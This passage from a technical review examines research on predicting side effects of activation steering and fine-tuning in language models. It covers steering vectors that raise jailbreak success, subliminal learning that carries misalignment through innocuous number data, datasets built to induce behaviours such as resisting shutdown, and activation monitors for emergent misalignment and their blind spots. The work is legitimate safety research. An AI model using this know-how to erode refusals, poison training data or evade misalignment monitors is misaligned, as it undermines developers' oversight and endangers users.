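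The best variant of cosine similarity, whitening, reached 23%. Whitening rescales the activations so that directions in which they naturally vary a lot don't dominate the comparison. It helped on both Gemma models but not on Qwen2.5-7B, and a developer couldn't know which models it would help without first measuring the side effects.

Part of the trouble may be that cosine similarity ignores what else the model represents. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines the damage from moving an activation from $h$ to $x$ as the average squared change along all the feature directions $f$ that the developer did not mean to affect:

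$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^\top(x-h))^2\big] = (x-h)^\top\,\Sigma_f\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma_f = \mathbb{E}[f f^\top]$$

Under this definition, two edits of the same size can do very different amounts of damage, depending on how many features lie along their paths. Cosine similarity also compares vectors only at the layer where steering happens, so it doesn't account for how later layers transform them.

### Deriving a forecast from unsteered text

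Ong and colleagues' own method does model the later layers. It needs 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, with a judge's scores for each answer and activations from two layers: the injection layer, where steering would take place, and a readout layer four or five layers later. Two linear fits come first. One predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and the other is a probe that predicts the score for behavior $j$ from the later activation:

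$$h_{\text{read}} \approx W h_{\text{inj}} + c, \qquad s_j \approx r_j \cdot h_{\text{read}} + b_j$$

Steering adds $\alpha\,\bar n\,v_i$ to $h_{\text{inj}}$. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$h'_{\text{read}} \approx W(h_{\text{inj}} + \alpha\,\bar n\,v_i) + c = h_{\text{read}} + \alpha\,\bar n\,W v_i$$

so the later activation moves by $\alpha\,\bar n\,W v_i$. The probe turns this movement into a change in score:

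$$\Delta s_j \approx \alpha\,\bar n\,(W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

The matrix records change per unit of strength, so $\alpha$ drops out. The scaling factor $\bar n$ is the same for every vector at a given layer and can go too, which leaves the forecast

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the steering vector is $v = (1, 0)$, and the probe for some other behavior is $r = (0.3, 0.9)$. Their dot product is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.9 = +0.30, which suggests that steering will strengthen the behavior. But if the layers between the steering vector and the probe turn $v$ into $Wv = (0.6, -0.8)$, the propagated forecast is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.54, so steering should weaken the behavior.

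The forecast can also change when the two behaviors swap roles, because it uses the steering vector of the behavior being steered and the probe of the behavior being affected. In the example, suppose the other behavior's steering vector is (0, 1), which the layers turn into (0.8, 0.6), and the first behavior's probe is (0.5, 0.1). The forecast for the effect of steering the other behavior on the first is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.46. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is zero in both cases.

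The calculation resembles the first-order estimates for ablation, but a gradient is specific to one prompt, whereas $W$ is a single average over all prompts, estimated from how the two layers vary together in ordinary text. It may therefore give wrong predictions for directions in which ordinary activations rarely move. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) had already used a linear map to predict a steering vector's effect on later features, but the researchers trained it on the measured effects of 50,000 steering vectors, while Ong and colleagues fit theirs without any steered activations.

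### How accurate are the forecasts?

Ong and colleagues tested the method by treating each behavior in turn as new, either as the steered behavior or as the target, and comparing the forecast effects with the measured ones. The table gives average rank correlations, first for new steered behaviors and then for new targets.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.23 |
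| Whitened cosine similarity | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
| Steering vector compared directly with probe | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Propagated forecast | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.35 / 0.37 |
| Probe applied to actual steered activations | 0.33 / 0.27 | 0.45 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.35 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.89 |

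The propagated forecast beat plain cosine similarity in all six comparisons, and the difference was significant in five. Its correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 are still far below the ceiling of 0.79 to 0.91. It put pairs of target behaviors in the right order 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most of the error comes from the probes. Running the steered model and applying the same probes to its activations was barely better than using the map, except on Gemma-3-12B. When Ong and colleagues refitted the probes to the measured side effects of other vectors, the correlation for a new vector rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The original probes therefore miss much of the information about side effects in the steered activations, probably because they were trained to recognize a behavior in ordinary text rather than to predict side effects. The refitted probes don't provide a forecast,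 because they require a matrix of measured side effects and a run of the steered model.

The table also leaves out the hardest targets. It covers only behaviors whose probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.76 in five of the six prompt sets, which left 42, 37 and 46 of the 67 behaviors. When all 67 were included, the propagated forecast's correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.30, and on Gemma-3-12B the forecast did slightly worse than comparing the vector directly with the probe. A developer can apply the same filter before steering, but then has no dependable forecast for the behaviors that fail it.

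The results for signs look better. Among the 10% of forecasts with the largest predicted effects, the sign was right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. When the actual effect was also among the largest 10%, the forecast sign was right at least 90% of the time. However, this top 10% of forecasts included only 18% to 23% of the largest actual effects.

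Cosine similarity predicted signs almost as well, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and the difference wasn't significant on any model. It explained very little of the variance, but a method can rank effects poorly overall and still get the signs right where its predictions are most extreme. The propagated forecast has a practical advantage because it requires only a probe for the target. Between 19% and 28% of the effects that cosine similarity flagged were on behaviors with no validated steering vector.

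Some behaviors respond to almost any steering. The identity of the target behavior alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the identity of the steered behavior explained 5% to 15%. Ong and colleagues ranked targets by their average sensitivity to other steering vectors, a much simpler method that predicted effect size better than the propagated forecast. Of the top five targets for each new vector, 42% to 54% were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the propagated forecast and about 10% expected by chance.

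Measuring average sensitivity requires steering the model with other vectors and grading the output, but this only has to be done once per model. A developer who steers the same model repeatedly could use sensitivity to choose which behaviors to test and the propagated forecast to predict whether each will increase or decrease.

The method can also estimate how disruptive a vector will be overall. Vectors with a longer $Wv$ tended to have larger total side effects, with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Some of this correlation reflects steering strength, because the most disruptive vectors degraded text at lower strengths and so had narrower strength ranges. After controlling for strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer significant.

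The broad findings were the same in all three models, but the behaviors with the most side effects differed, so a developer would need to fit new probes and a new map for each model. None of the three has more than 12 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

### Predicting disturbances inside the model

In an independent test, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured side effects on the model's internal features and logits instead of using a judge. Duan steered with 300 sparse-autoencoder features in each of four models, from GPT-2-small to Llama-3.1-8B. By the first-order reasoning behind attribution patching, steering should disturb many later features if the steered direction overlaps with many of their gradients. Duan used simpler statistics than these gradients, such as how many other features point in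 similar directions, which features tend to be active together, and how much the direction would change the logits if it went straight to the output.

A regression on these statistics predicted how many later features the steering would disturb, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 on held-out features. The most informative statistic was the crowding of similar directions in GPT-2-small (0.47) and the direct effect on the logits in Llama-3.1-8B (0.46).

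Duan then used the regression to pick features that should steer cleanly and features that shouldn't, and tested both groups on new text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first group disturbed 26% fewer later features for the same effect on the logits, but its effects were no more consistent from one text to another. On Pythia-70M, the first group's effects were more consistent, but there was no significant reduction in disturbance. On GPT-2-small, the first group did better on both measures.

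These correlations are higher than Ong and colleagues', but the task is easier because Duan steered at a single token and measured the immediate result without generating text. A disturbed feature may also have no visible effect on the answer, so the method can help choose among features but can't identify which behaviors will change.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction predict damage to safety?

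Developers worry most that steering will make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. A common check is to measure the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. If the vector points against that direction, steering should make the model more willing to comply. Researchers disagree about whether this check works.

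The best evidence that side effects can be forecast comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models with nine vectors each, for traits such as sycophancy and openness, and measured how the share of harmful requests that succeeded changed with steering strength. When the request also told the model to begin with a compliant sentence, this change correlated with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction at −0.92 to −0.95 in five models, but at 0.15 in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. In those five models, vectors that pointed against refusal made attacks succeed more often. For plain harmful requests, the correlation was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six. Nine vectors are a small sample, but correlations this strong in so many models are unlikely to be due to chance.

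Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Rogue Scalpel*. The 30 sparse-autoencoder features that had made Llama-3.1-8B comply with the most harmful requests had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with the refusal direction. Two random directions in that model's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, so these features barely overlapped with the refusal direction.

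The two results are compatible. Korznikov and colleagues selected only harmful features, so their measurement can't show whether damage tends to increase with overlap. It does show that a vector can do damage with almost no overlap, so a similarity near zero doesn't mean the vector is safe. A strongly negative similarity may still be a useful warning.

Ong and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the first one. Across 46 to 51 vectors per model, the correlations between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. The check works only if the correlation is clearly positive, but the upper ends of the 95% intervals are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the conflicting results.

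The two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues counted harmful answers to plainly harmful requests. Ong and colleagues averaged a refusal score over 96 prompts. Only 16 of these bordered on harmful, and most of the others gave the model little reason to refuse, so averaging could have diluted a real effect. Ong and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 13, while Li and colleagues used layer 19. Running one set of vectors through both tests would show which of these differences matters.

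Even where similarity predicts the damage, the overlap itself causes only part of it. Li and colleagues removed the overlap from each vector $v$ by subtracting its component along the refusal direction $\hat r$:

$$v^\perp = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers restore what was removed. The abstract of the July 2026 version therefore attributes the damage to overlap with a refusal subspace, meaning a set of directions.

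A follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), supports the idea that another direction matters more. Li and Kasneci searched for the direction whose removal from a steering vector best restored refusals without losing the intended effect or increasing refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three steered behaviors and seven types of attack.

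| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steering without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steering without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction helped by at most eight percentage points, while removing the learned direction undid nearly all of the damage, or more than all of it. The intended effect stayed at 88% to 113% of its original size on average. Checking a vector's similarity to the standard refusal direction can therefore miss most of what makes the vector unsafe. Measuring similarity to the learned direction instead wouldn't give a forecast, because finding that direction requires running the steered model on harmful prompts.

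## Can the effects of fine-tuning be forecast before training?

Developers choose the change to the activations directly when they use ablation or steering, but in fine-tuning they choose only the training examples, and the training run determines how the weights change. A forecast made before training therefore has to predict the change in the model from those examples.

### Data that look harmless

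*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) showed that reading the training examples can fail completely as a way to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the sequences alone. The student came to like owls too, even when the researchers had removed any references to the trait from the data. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment through the same effect, called *subliminal learning*.

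Wang and colleagues used a dataset of this kind for pandas. One of its prompts is a request to extend the list 195, 323, 338. The answer is 343, 358, 373 in the panda set and 355, 374, 393 in a neutral control set, and neither answer has any visible connection to pandas.

*Subliminal Learning*, the group's summary of the original experiments, reports that the effect occurred only when teacher and student shared the same base model. Training on the same numbers can therefore change one model's preferences but not another's, so a prediction based only on the text can't be right for both models. A measurement that uses the model's activations could in principle distinguish the two cases.

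### Simulating training with an average activation

Wang and colleagues call the task of predicting such behavior from the data Data2Behavior. Their method is the simulated edit that adds the training data's average activation to the original model while it answers test questions. With $n$ training examples, the activation $a^{(\ell)}$ at every layer $\ell$ becomes

$$\tilde a^{(\ell)} = a^{(\ell)} + \alpha\,\bar h^{(\ell)}, \qquad \bar h^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(\ell,T)}$$

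where $T$ is the final token of each example and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prediction is the share of sampled answers that show the behavior, so the method still depends on sampling and grading text. It also requires someone to choose the test questions. To predict the effect of the panda data, Wang and colleagues asked the model about its favorite animal and counted the answers that mentioned pandas. A developer who didn't suspect pandas would have no reason to ask.

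The method steers with the average activation over one dataset, whereas most steering vectors are a difference between two groups. Suppose the activations average (10, 0.5) over the panda set and (10, 0.1) over the control set, and the second coordinate stands for pandas. The difference of means, (0, 0.4), isolates the panda signal, but the method adds a multiple of (10, 0.5), most of which is common to both sets. This may be why the model often starts producing nonsense when $\alpha$ reaches about 3. Mixed data would make the problem worse. If only one example in 100 came from the panda set, the second coordinate would average 0.104, barely above the control set's 0.1. Wang and colleagues tested only datasets in which every example came from a biased source, and they acknowledge that mixtures would be harder.

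### Predicted and actual preferences

Besides the panda set, Wang and colleagues used three datasets of ordinary requests with short answers. For one, a model told to love Ronald Reagan wrote the answers. People and language models then removed anything that seemed related to him. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite.

| Preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
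|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method predicted a rise of 13 percentage points, but the actual rise was 89. For New York, it predicted a small rise, but the preference almost disappeared.

Predicting the right direction in three cases out of four isn't much evidence of skill. Each dataset was meant to strengthen a preference, so always guessing "up" would have scored the same. The predicted changes were all between 7 and 13 points, while the actual ones ranged from −72 to +89. The predictions are in the right order, but those for Reagan and pandas differ by only 0.2 points, and those for the UK and New York by 0.4.

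Fine-tuning on the neutral control data also cut that preference, to 0.8%, which partly explains the New York result. The collapse came from fine-tuning in general. The New York data left the preference 2.6 points higher than the control data did, which is the direction the method predicted. But a developer wants to know what the trained model will do, and the method predicted no notable change for the control data either. The collapse may have occurred because the score for Qwen3-14B also counted mentions in the reasoning the model writes before an answer, and training on very short answers may have shortened that reasoning.

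The hidden signal was still visible inside the model. Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to 200 training examples and found that, by the last token, the New York data made "New York City" more probable than the control data did. The same was true of Qwen3-14B, so someone who read the data correctly would still have made the wrong prediction about the trained model.

The comparison methods did worse, but they were weak. A keyword search found nothing, and GPT-4o also found nothing when asked to rate examples for hidden signals. Adding random vectors lowered all four preferences. Wang and colleagues also recorded a prediction as zero whenever it fell within a certain distance of the original rate, so a zero in their results doesn't always mean that a preference had vanished. That distance varied between models and tasks.

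### Predicted and actual safety

To measure safety, Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers from Qwen3-14B to each of 200 adversarial prompts. Before training, 40.75% of the answers were unsafe.

| Training data | Unsafe after training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
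| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |

With 2,000 answers per condition, the standard error of a difference is up to about 1.5 points, so the first dataset may have had no effect. The method correctly predicted that the other three would make the model less safe, but its average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. It also ranked both instruction datasets as more dangerous than both code datasets, when the opposite was true.

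### Choosing the scaling coefficient

The predictions depend heavily on $\alpha$, and Wang and colleagues describe two ways of choosing it. In the main text, they select the best result for values between 0 and 8. If "best" means closest to the real outcome, nobody could make that choice before training. In the appendix, they take the largest value at which the model still writes coherently. A developer could follow this rule before training, but it would require several rounds of sampling.

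The safety results for the instruction data fit the second description. The reported predictions use $\alpha = 2$, and at $\alpha = 3$ the unsafe rate fell to about 1% or less. Using $\alpha = 1$ would have given more accurate predictions for both datasets, 43.25% and 46.90%.

The Reagan prediction was too low at every setting tested. With averages taken over 4 to 256 examples, the predicted preference never exceeded 21.4% at any value of $\alpha$. It rose until $\alpha$ reached 2, then fell as the generated text became incoherent. The rule therefore overestimates the small safety effects and greatly underestimates the largest preference effect, so no single correction factor would fix both.

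Another reason for caution is that, for the instructions that include safety topics, subtracting the average raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did. The rise predicted by adding the average therefore can't be due only to what the data would teach the model. The dataset without safety topics didn't have this problem, since subtracting its average didn't raise the rate noticeably.

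A fair test would set $\alpha$ using some datasets, predict the effects of others, and count the time spent searching for $\alpha$. On Qwen3-14B, the method took about 450 seconds, while fine-tuning took 2,519 on the panda data and 1,708 on the New York data. If the 450 seconds cover one value of $\alpha$, trying four would take longer than fine-tuning on the New York data. The saving was larger on Gemma-3-12B, where the method took around 700 seconds and fine-tuning took 5,643 to 7,371.

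### What a careful reader can predict

Newer language models predict the effects of training data much better than a keyword search does. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 datasets, many of which look like ordinary training data but change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. They showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers, who chose one of eight possible side effects for each. The researchers chose an effect that the dataset had 63% of the time, and a version of GPT-5.6 did so 86% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets had several effects, and always answering "resisting shutdown" would have scored about 67%. When only the effect that each dataset was built to produce counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, with chance at 12.5%.

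Most of these side effects don't depend on a shared base model. Ye and colleagues developed the datasets on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets produced their side effects on all five other models tested. The figure was 53% for datasets whose side effects none of three AI auditors had predicted. The effects that are hardest to see in the text therefore seem to depend more on the model.

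*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested text-based predictions on over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given type of misbehavior. Frontier models that answered the questions directly had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65. In a second method, a language model rated how strongly and how broadly each dataset encouraged misbehavior. A regression combined these ratings with how often each type of misbehavior had emerged in earlier fine-tunes and how often the target model already showed it. The regression reached an AUROC of 0.801 on held-out models and datasets. The target model's existing behavior was a poor predictor by itself, with an AUROC of 0.410.

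An internal signal should therefore have to beat 0.80 to be worth computing. Chen and colleagues did not run Wang and colleagues' method, saying that many of their test models are proprietary. But most of the five, including DeepSeek-V3.1, have open weights, so the comparison is possible on those. The text-based method also has limits. It learned from multiple-choice results, and the problem datasets contain examples of bad behavior that a reader can find, whereas number sequences do not.

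### Similarity to the safety training data

Some advance signals predict one specific side effect, the loss of refusals. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, proposed that safety training is less durable when it resembles the later fine-tuning data. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity between final-token activations in a model without safety training. For each fine-tuning dataset, they gave Llama-2 models safety training on the 5,000 most similar examples from a pool, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000. They then fine-tuned each model and measured its share of unsafe answers:

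| Model and fine-tuning data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, general instructions | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, chat summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 7B, harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| 13B, chat summaries | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

Similarity usually predicted which safety training would hold up better than a random selection, but the differences were small, and on harmful examples the least similar set did worst. Part of the 13B model's large gap may have existed before fine-tuning, when training on the most similar examples gave an average of 16.7% unsafe answers, compared with 10.3% for the least similar. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. Using all 7,774 examples reduced the 7B model's unsafe rate after instruction tuning to 32.3%, lower than with any selection of 5,000.

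Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies offering fine-tuning could compare a customer's data with the safety data of several models and choose the model whose data is least similar. Their experiments partly support this use. They didn't test whether similarity can predict which of several customers' datasets will damage a given model most.

### Scoring how fragile a model's refusals are

Another approach leaves the fine-tuning data out and scores the model itself. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, compare a safety-trained model with its base version on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. At each layer, they find the direction $v_\ell$ along which activations vary a lot in the trained model but little in the base model. Their Geometric Fragility Score is

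$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\big)$$

where $d_\ell$ is the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along $v_\ell$, in standard deviations, and $r_\ell$ is the usual refusal direction. A high score means that the two kinds of prompt separate strongly, in late layers, along directions other than the refusal direction.

The researchers computed the score for seven models, then fine-tuned each on up to 200 harmless examples and tested it on 50 harmful requests. After training on 200 examples, six of the models complied with every request. Gemma-2-9B, which had the lowest score (1.315), complied with an average of 68% over three runs.

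This is one correct prediction. Five of the models were safe to begin with, so a random score would have had a one in five chance of ranking Gemma lowest. The other models all reached 100%, so their results can't be used to check the rest of the ranking. Gemma also reached 100% at some smaller training sizes. Lee and colleagues did not compare the score with a simpler predictor, and they say it isn't a calibrated forecast.

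A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), gives a reason to doubt scores based on separation. It reports that probes could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in base models without safety training, with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944. The safety-trained versions scored only slightly higher, at 0.946 to 0.976. Most of the separation therefore comes from pretraining and is weak evidence of how durable the refusals are. The fragility score may correct for some of this because it includes a comparison with the base model.

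### Gradients and the first few training steps

The closest equivalent to attribution patching uses gradients with respect to the weights. Choose some test prompts $x$ and write two answers to each, $y^+$ with the behavior and $y^-$ without it. The model's tendency toward the behavior is then

$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(y^+\mid x) - \log p(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

In plain gradient descent, one training step of size $\eta$ on example $i$ changes the weights by $\eta\,\nabla \log p(y_i\mid x_i)$, so

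$$\Delta\Phi \approx \eta\;\nabla\Phi \cdot \nabla \log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

An example scores highly if learning it also makes the behavior more likely, whatever its text is about. The score needs no sampling because it uses only fixed responses. Ye and colleagues used this kind of score to train a model that rewrites ordinary data so that fine-tuning on it produces a chosen side effect. The method consistently found datasets that produced the side effect after real fine-tuning, so the gradients contain useful information. But they used the scores to design data and didn't measure how accurately the scores would rank existing datasets.

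They also tried a simpler score from earlier research, which doesn't need gradients. It measures how much more probable a response becomes when a system prompt tells the model to have the trait. In subliminal learning, numbers written by an owl-loving teacher might be slightly more probable under such a prompt, a difference no human reader could notice. For each of eight behaviors, they selected the highest-scoring examples from ordinary data, and four of the resulting datasets had the intended effect. The score was designed for a different type of training data, so this test may understate how well it works.

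Similarity to known harmful data predicts damage to safety less well than one might expect. Hsiung and colleagues compared the effects of fine-tuning on two sets of 100 examples. The first set contained harmless examples that a method from earlier research had picked for their resemblance to harmful ones, and the second contained list-style questions found by clustering alone. Fine-tuning on the list questions did 15.7% more damage to safety.

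A gradient describes a single step, while training takes hundreds or thousands, but some damage appears early. *GradShield* (2026) tracked the most probable first word of three models' answers as fine-tuning weakened their refusals. At first, it was usually "I", as in "I cannot". It changed to "Sure" within 10 to 15 steps in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and after 20 to 25 in Llama-2. To detect this kind of damage, a developer could run a few dozen training steps and read the first token's logits, without running a simulation or choosing a coefficient. This would measure damage after training had started instead of forecasting it, and it could miss side effects that take longer to appear.

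## Can activations show that a fine-tuned checkpoint has become misaligned?

Activation-based forecasts of fine-tuning's effects have been weak so far, but a developer can also measure activations during training. The most thoroughly tested method is Nghiem and colleagues' monitor for emergent misalignment, which uses a regression to predict a checkpoint's rate of misaligned answers from its drift along seven trait directions.

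### Seven numbers for each checkpoint

The directions represent honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. Nghiem and colleagues compute them once, from the original model, and reuse them at every checkpoint, which assumes the directions keep their meaning during training. They take all seven from one layer, which they chose because steering there changed the model's text strongly without making it incoherent.

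Let $\bar h^{(0)}$ be the average activation over the 115 neutral prompts before training, and $\bar h^{(k)}$ the average at checkpoint $k$. The reading for trait $t$, with direction $d_t$, is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \frac{(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)})\cdot d_t}{\lVert \bar h^{(0)}\rVert}$$

If the original activation has length 50 and training moves it 6 units against the harmlessness direction, the harmlessness reading is −6/50, or −0.12. Dividing by the original length puts different models on a similar scale, since their activations differ in length by a factor of up to 80.

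To calibrate a regression for each model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with LoRA on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, math problems, and a mostly benign mixture that includes some harmful requests with compliant answers. They did three runs per model and dataset, each with 1,000 examples and 13 checkpoints. At every checkpoint, the model answered 72 open-ended questions once each, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

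The threshold for labeling a checkpoint dangerous is 6% misaligned answers, so a checkpoint with 72 usable answers needs at least five misaligned ones. Checkpoints near the threshold can therefore get either label by chance, and no monitor could be expected to classify them all correctly.

### Results on new datasets

The main test used 36 runs on three datasets not used for calibration: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Nghiem and colleagues tried three kinds of regression. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged five of the 251 safe ones. The table compares it with regressions that used other inputs, showing for each the version that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

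| Input to the regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of LoRA weight changes, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven principal components of the drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Size of the drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| 256 sparse-autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
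| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Size of LoRA weight changes, in total | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The principal components are the directions along which activations varied most across the calibration checkpoints. A random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for traits unrelated to safety, such as formality and humor, and 43.9% when it used sets of seven random directions.

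The trait directions have a much smaller lead in ranking checkpoints. The size of the drift, a single number that needs no trait directions, had an AUROC of 0.959. Another version of the sparse-autoencoder regression ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.975, but missed 41.9% of the dangerous ones because it predicted rates that were too low. Much of the monitor's advantage comes from predicting rates on the correct side of the 6% threshold.

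The choice of regression also matters. With the same seven readings, gradient boosting missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones. Ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum, missed 16.6% and flagged 21.1%. The calibration data gave little reason to prefer the random forest. In cross-validation it was at most 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the others, while gradient boosting had a higher AUROC (0.916 against 0.889). A developer could reasonably have chosen gradient boosting and had almost six times as many false alarms as with the random forest.

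The "dangerous" labels seem sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the final answers from all 36 runs and put every run on the same side of the threshold as GPT-4o had. The monitor's predictions also agreed on 96.4% of checkpoints with a separate safety test that used 140 other prompts and a different grader.

### How new were the new datasets?

The number sequences never pushed any of the four models above 6%, so all 24 dangerous runs came from the two datasets of bad advice. One of those datasets contains medical questions, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. The test shows that a monitor calibrated on one kind of bad advice recognizes other kinds. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the monitor would recognize misalignment from any source.

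Nghiem and colleagues examined this by removing all advice datasets from the calibration, adding a dataset of stories that endorse reckless behavior in extreme sports, and testing on advice alone. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints overall and 31.7% on Qwen. Without the sports stories, it missed 68% overall, including every dangerous checkpoint on Llama, Qwen and Gemma. On Mistral it missed only 1.9%.

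The regression method explains most of this collapse. A random forest predicts by averaging rates from its calibration data, so it can't predict a rate above the highest of them. Without the advice and sports data, Qwen and Gemma had no calibration checkpoints with rates above 6%, so the forest couldn't have raised an alarm whatever the activations were. Llama had three such checkpoints and Mistral had 65. To calibrate this monitor, a developer has to deliberately produce enough misaligned checkpoints to train the regression.

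### How many directions does it need?

The monitor probably doesn't need all seven directions. The researchers removed traits one by one, using only calibration data to decide which to drop, and then tested the smaller sets. The honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility directions together made as few errors as all seven, and the honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints.

However, the calibration data isn't a reliable basis for choosing a subset of traits. By another reasonable criterion, the worst cross-validation result on any model, the best subset was harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking. That subset missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including all of the dangerous Llama checkpoints. The ranking of traits by usefulness also varied between models, with a median rank correlation of only 0.04. Keeping all seven traits is a precaution that takes little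 extra effort.

It also means the readings shouldn't be taken literally. The directions overlap, so a fall along the honesty direction doesn't establish that a model has become dishonest. Nghiem and colleagues treat the seven directions as a coordinate system rather than as separate tests of seven behaviors.

### Drift from harmless training

About 79% of the variation in the drift readings lay along a single axis, which mostly represents less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. This axis is not specific to misalignment, because harmless training moves models along it too. On Llama and Gemma, training on math problems and training on bad medical advice moved the readings in almost the same direction, but by different distances.

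Distance along this axis isn't always enough either. Two Llama models, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on wrong professional advice, moved equally far along it, but the first gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the second 29.2%. Their readings on the individual traits differed, which is why the full set of traits did better than the axis alone. The axis alone missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

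To separate the effects of harmful content from those of training in general, the researchers compared two versions of the extreme-sports data. For each prompt, one version had the original reckless story and the other had a safety-conscious story that GPT-4o wrote. They trained each of the four models three times on 1,000 reckless stories and three times on 1,000 safe ones. Average misalignment rates were 7.4% to 26.4% after training on the reckless stories, depending on the model, and at most 0.5% after training on the safe ones.

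| Model | Drift from safe stories, as a share of drift from reckless ones | Predicted misalignment after safe stories | Predicted misalignment after reckless stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 3.4% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 2.5% | 6.4% |

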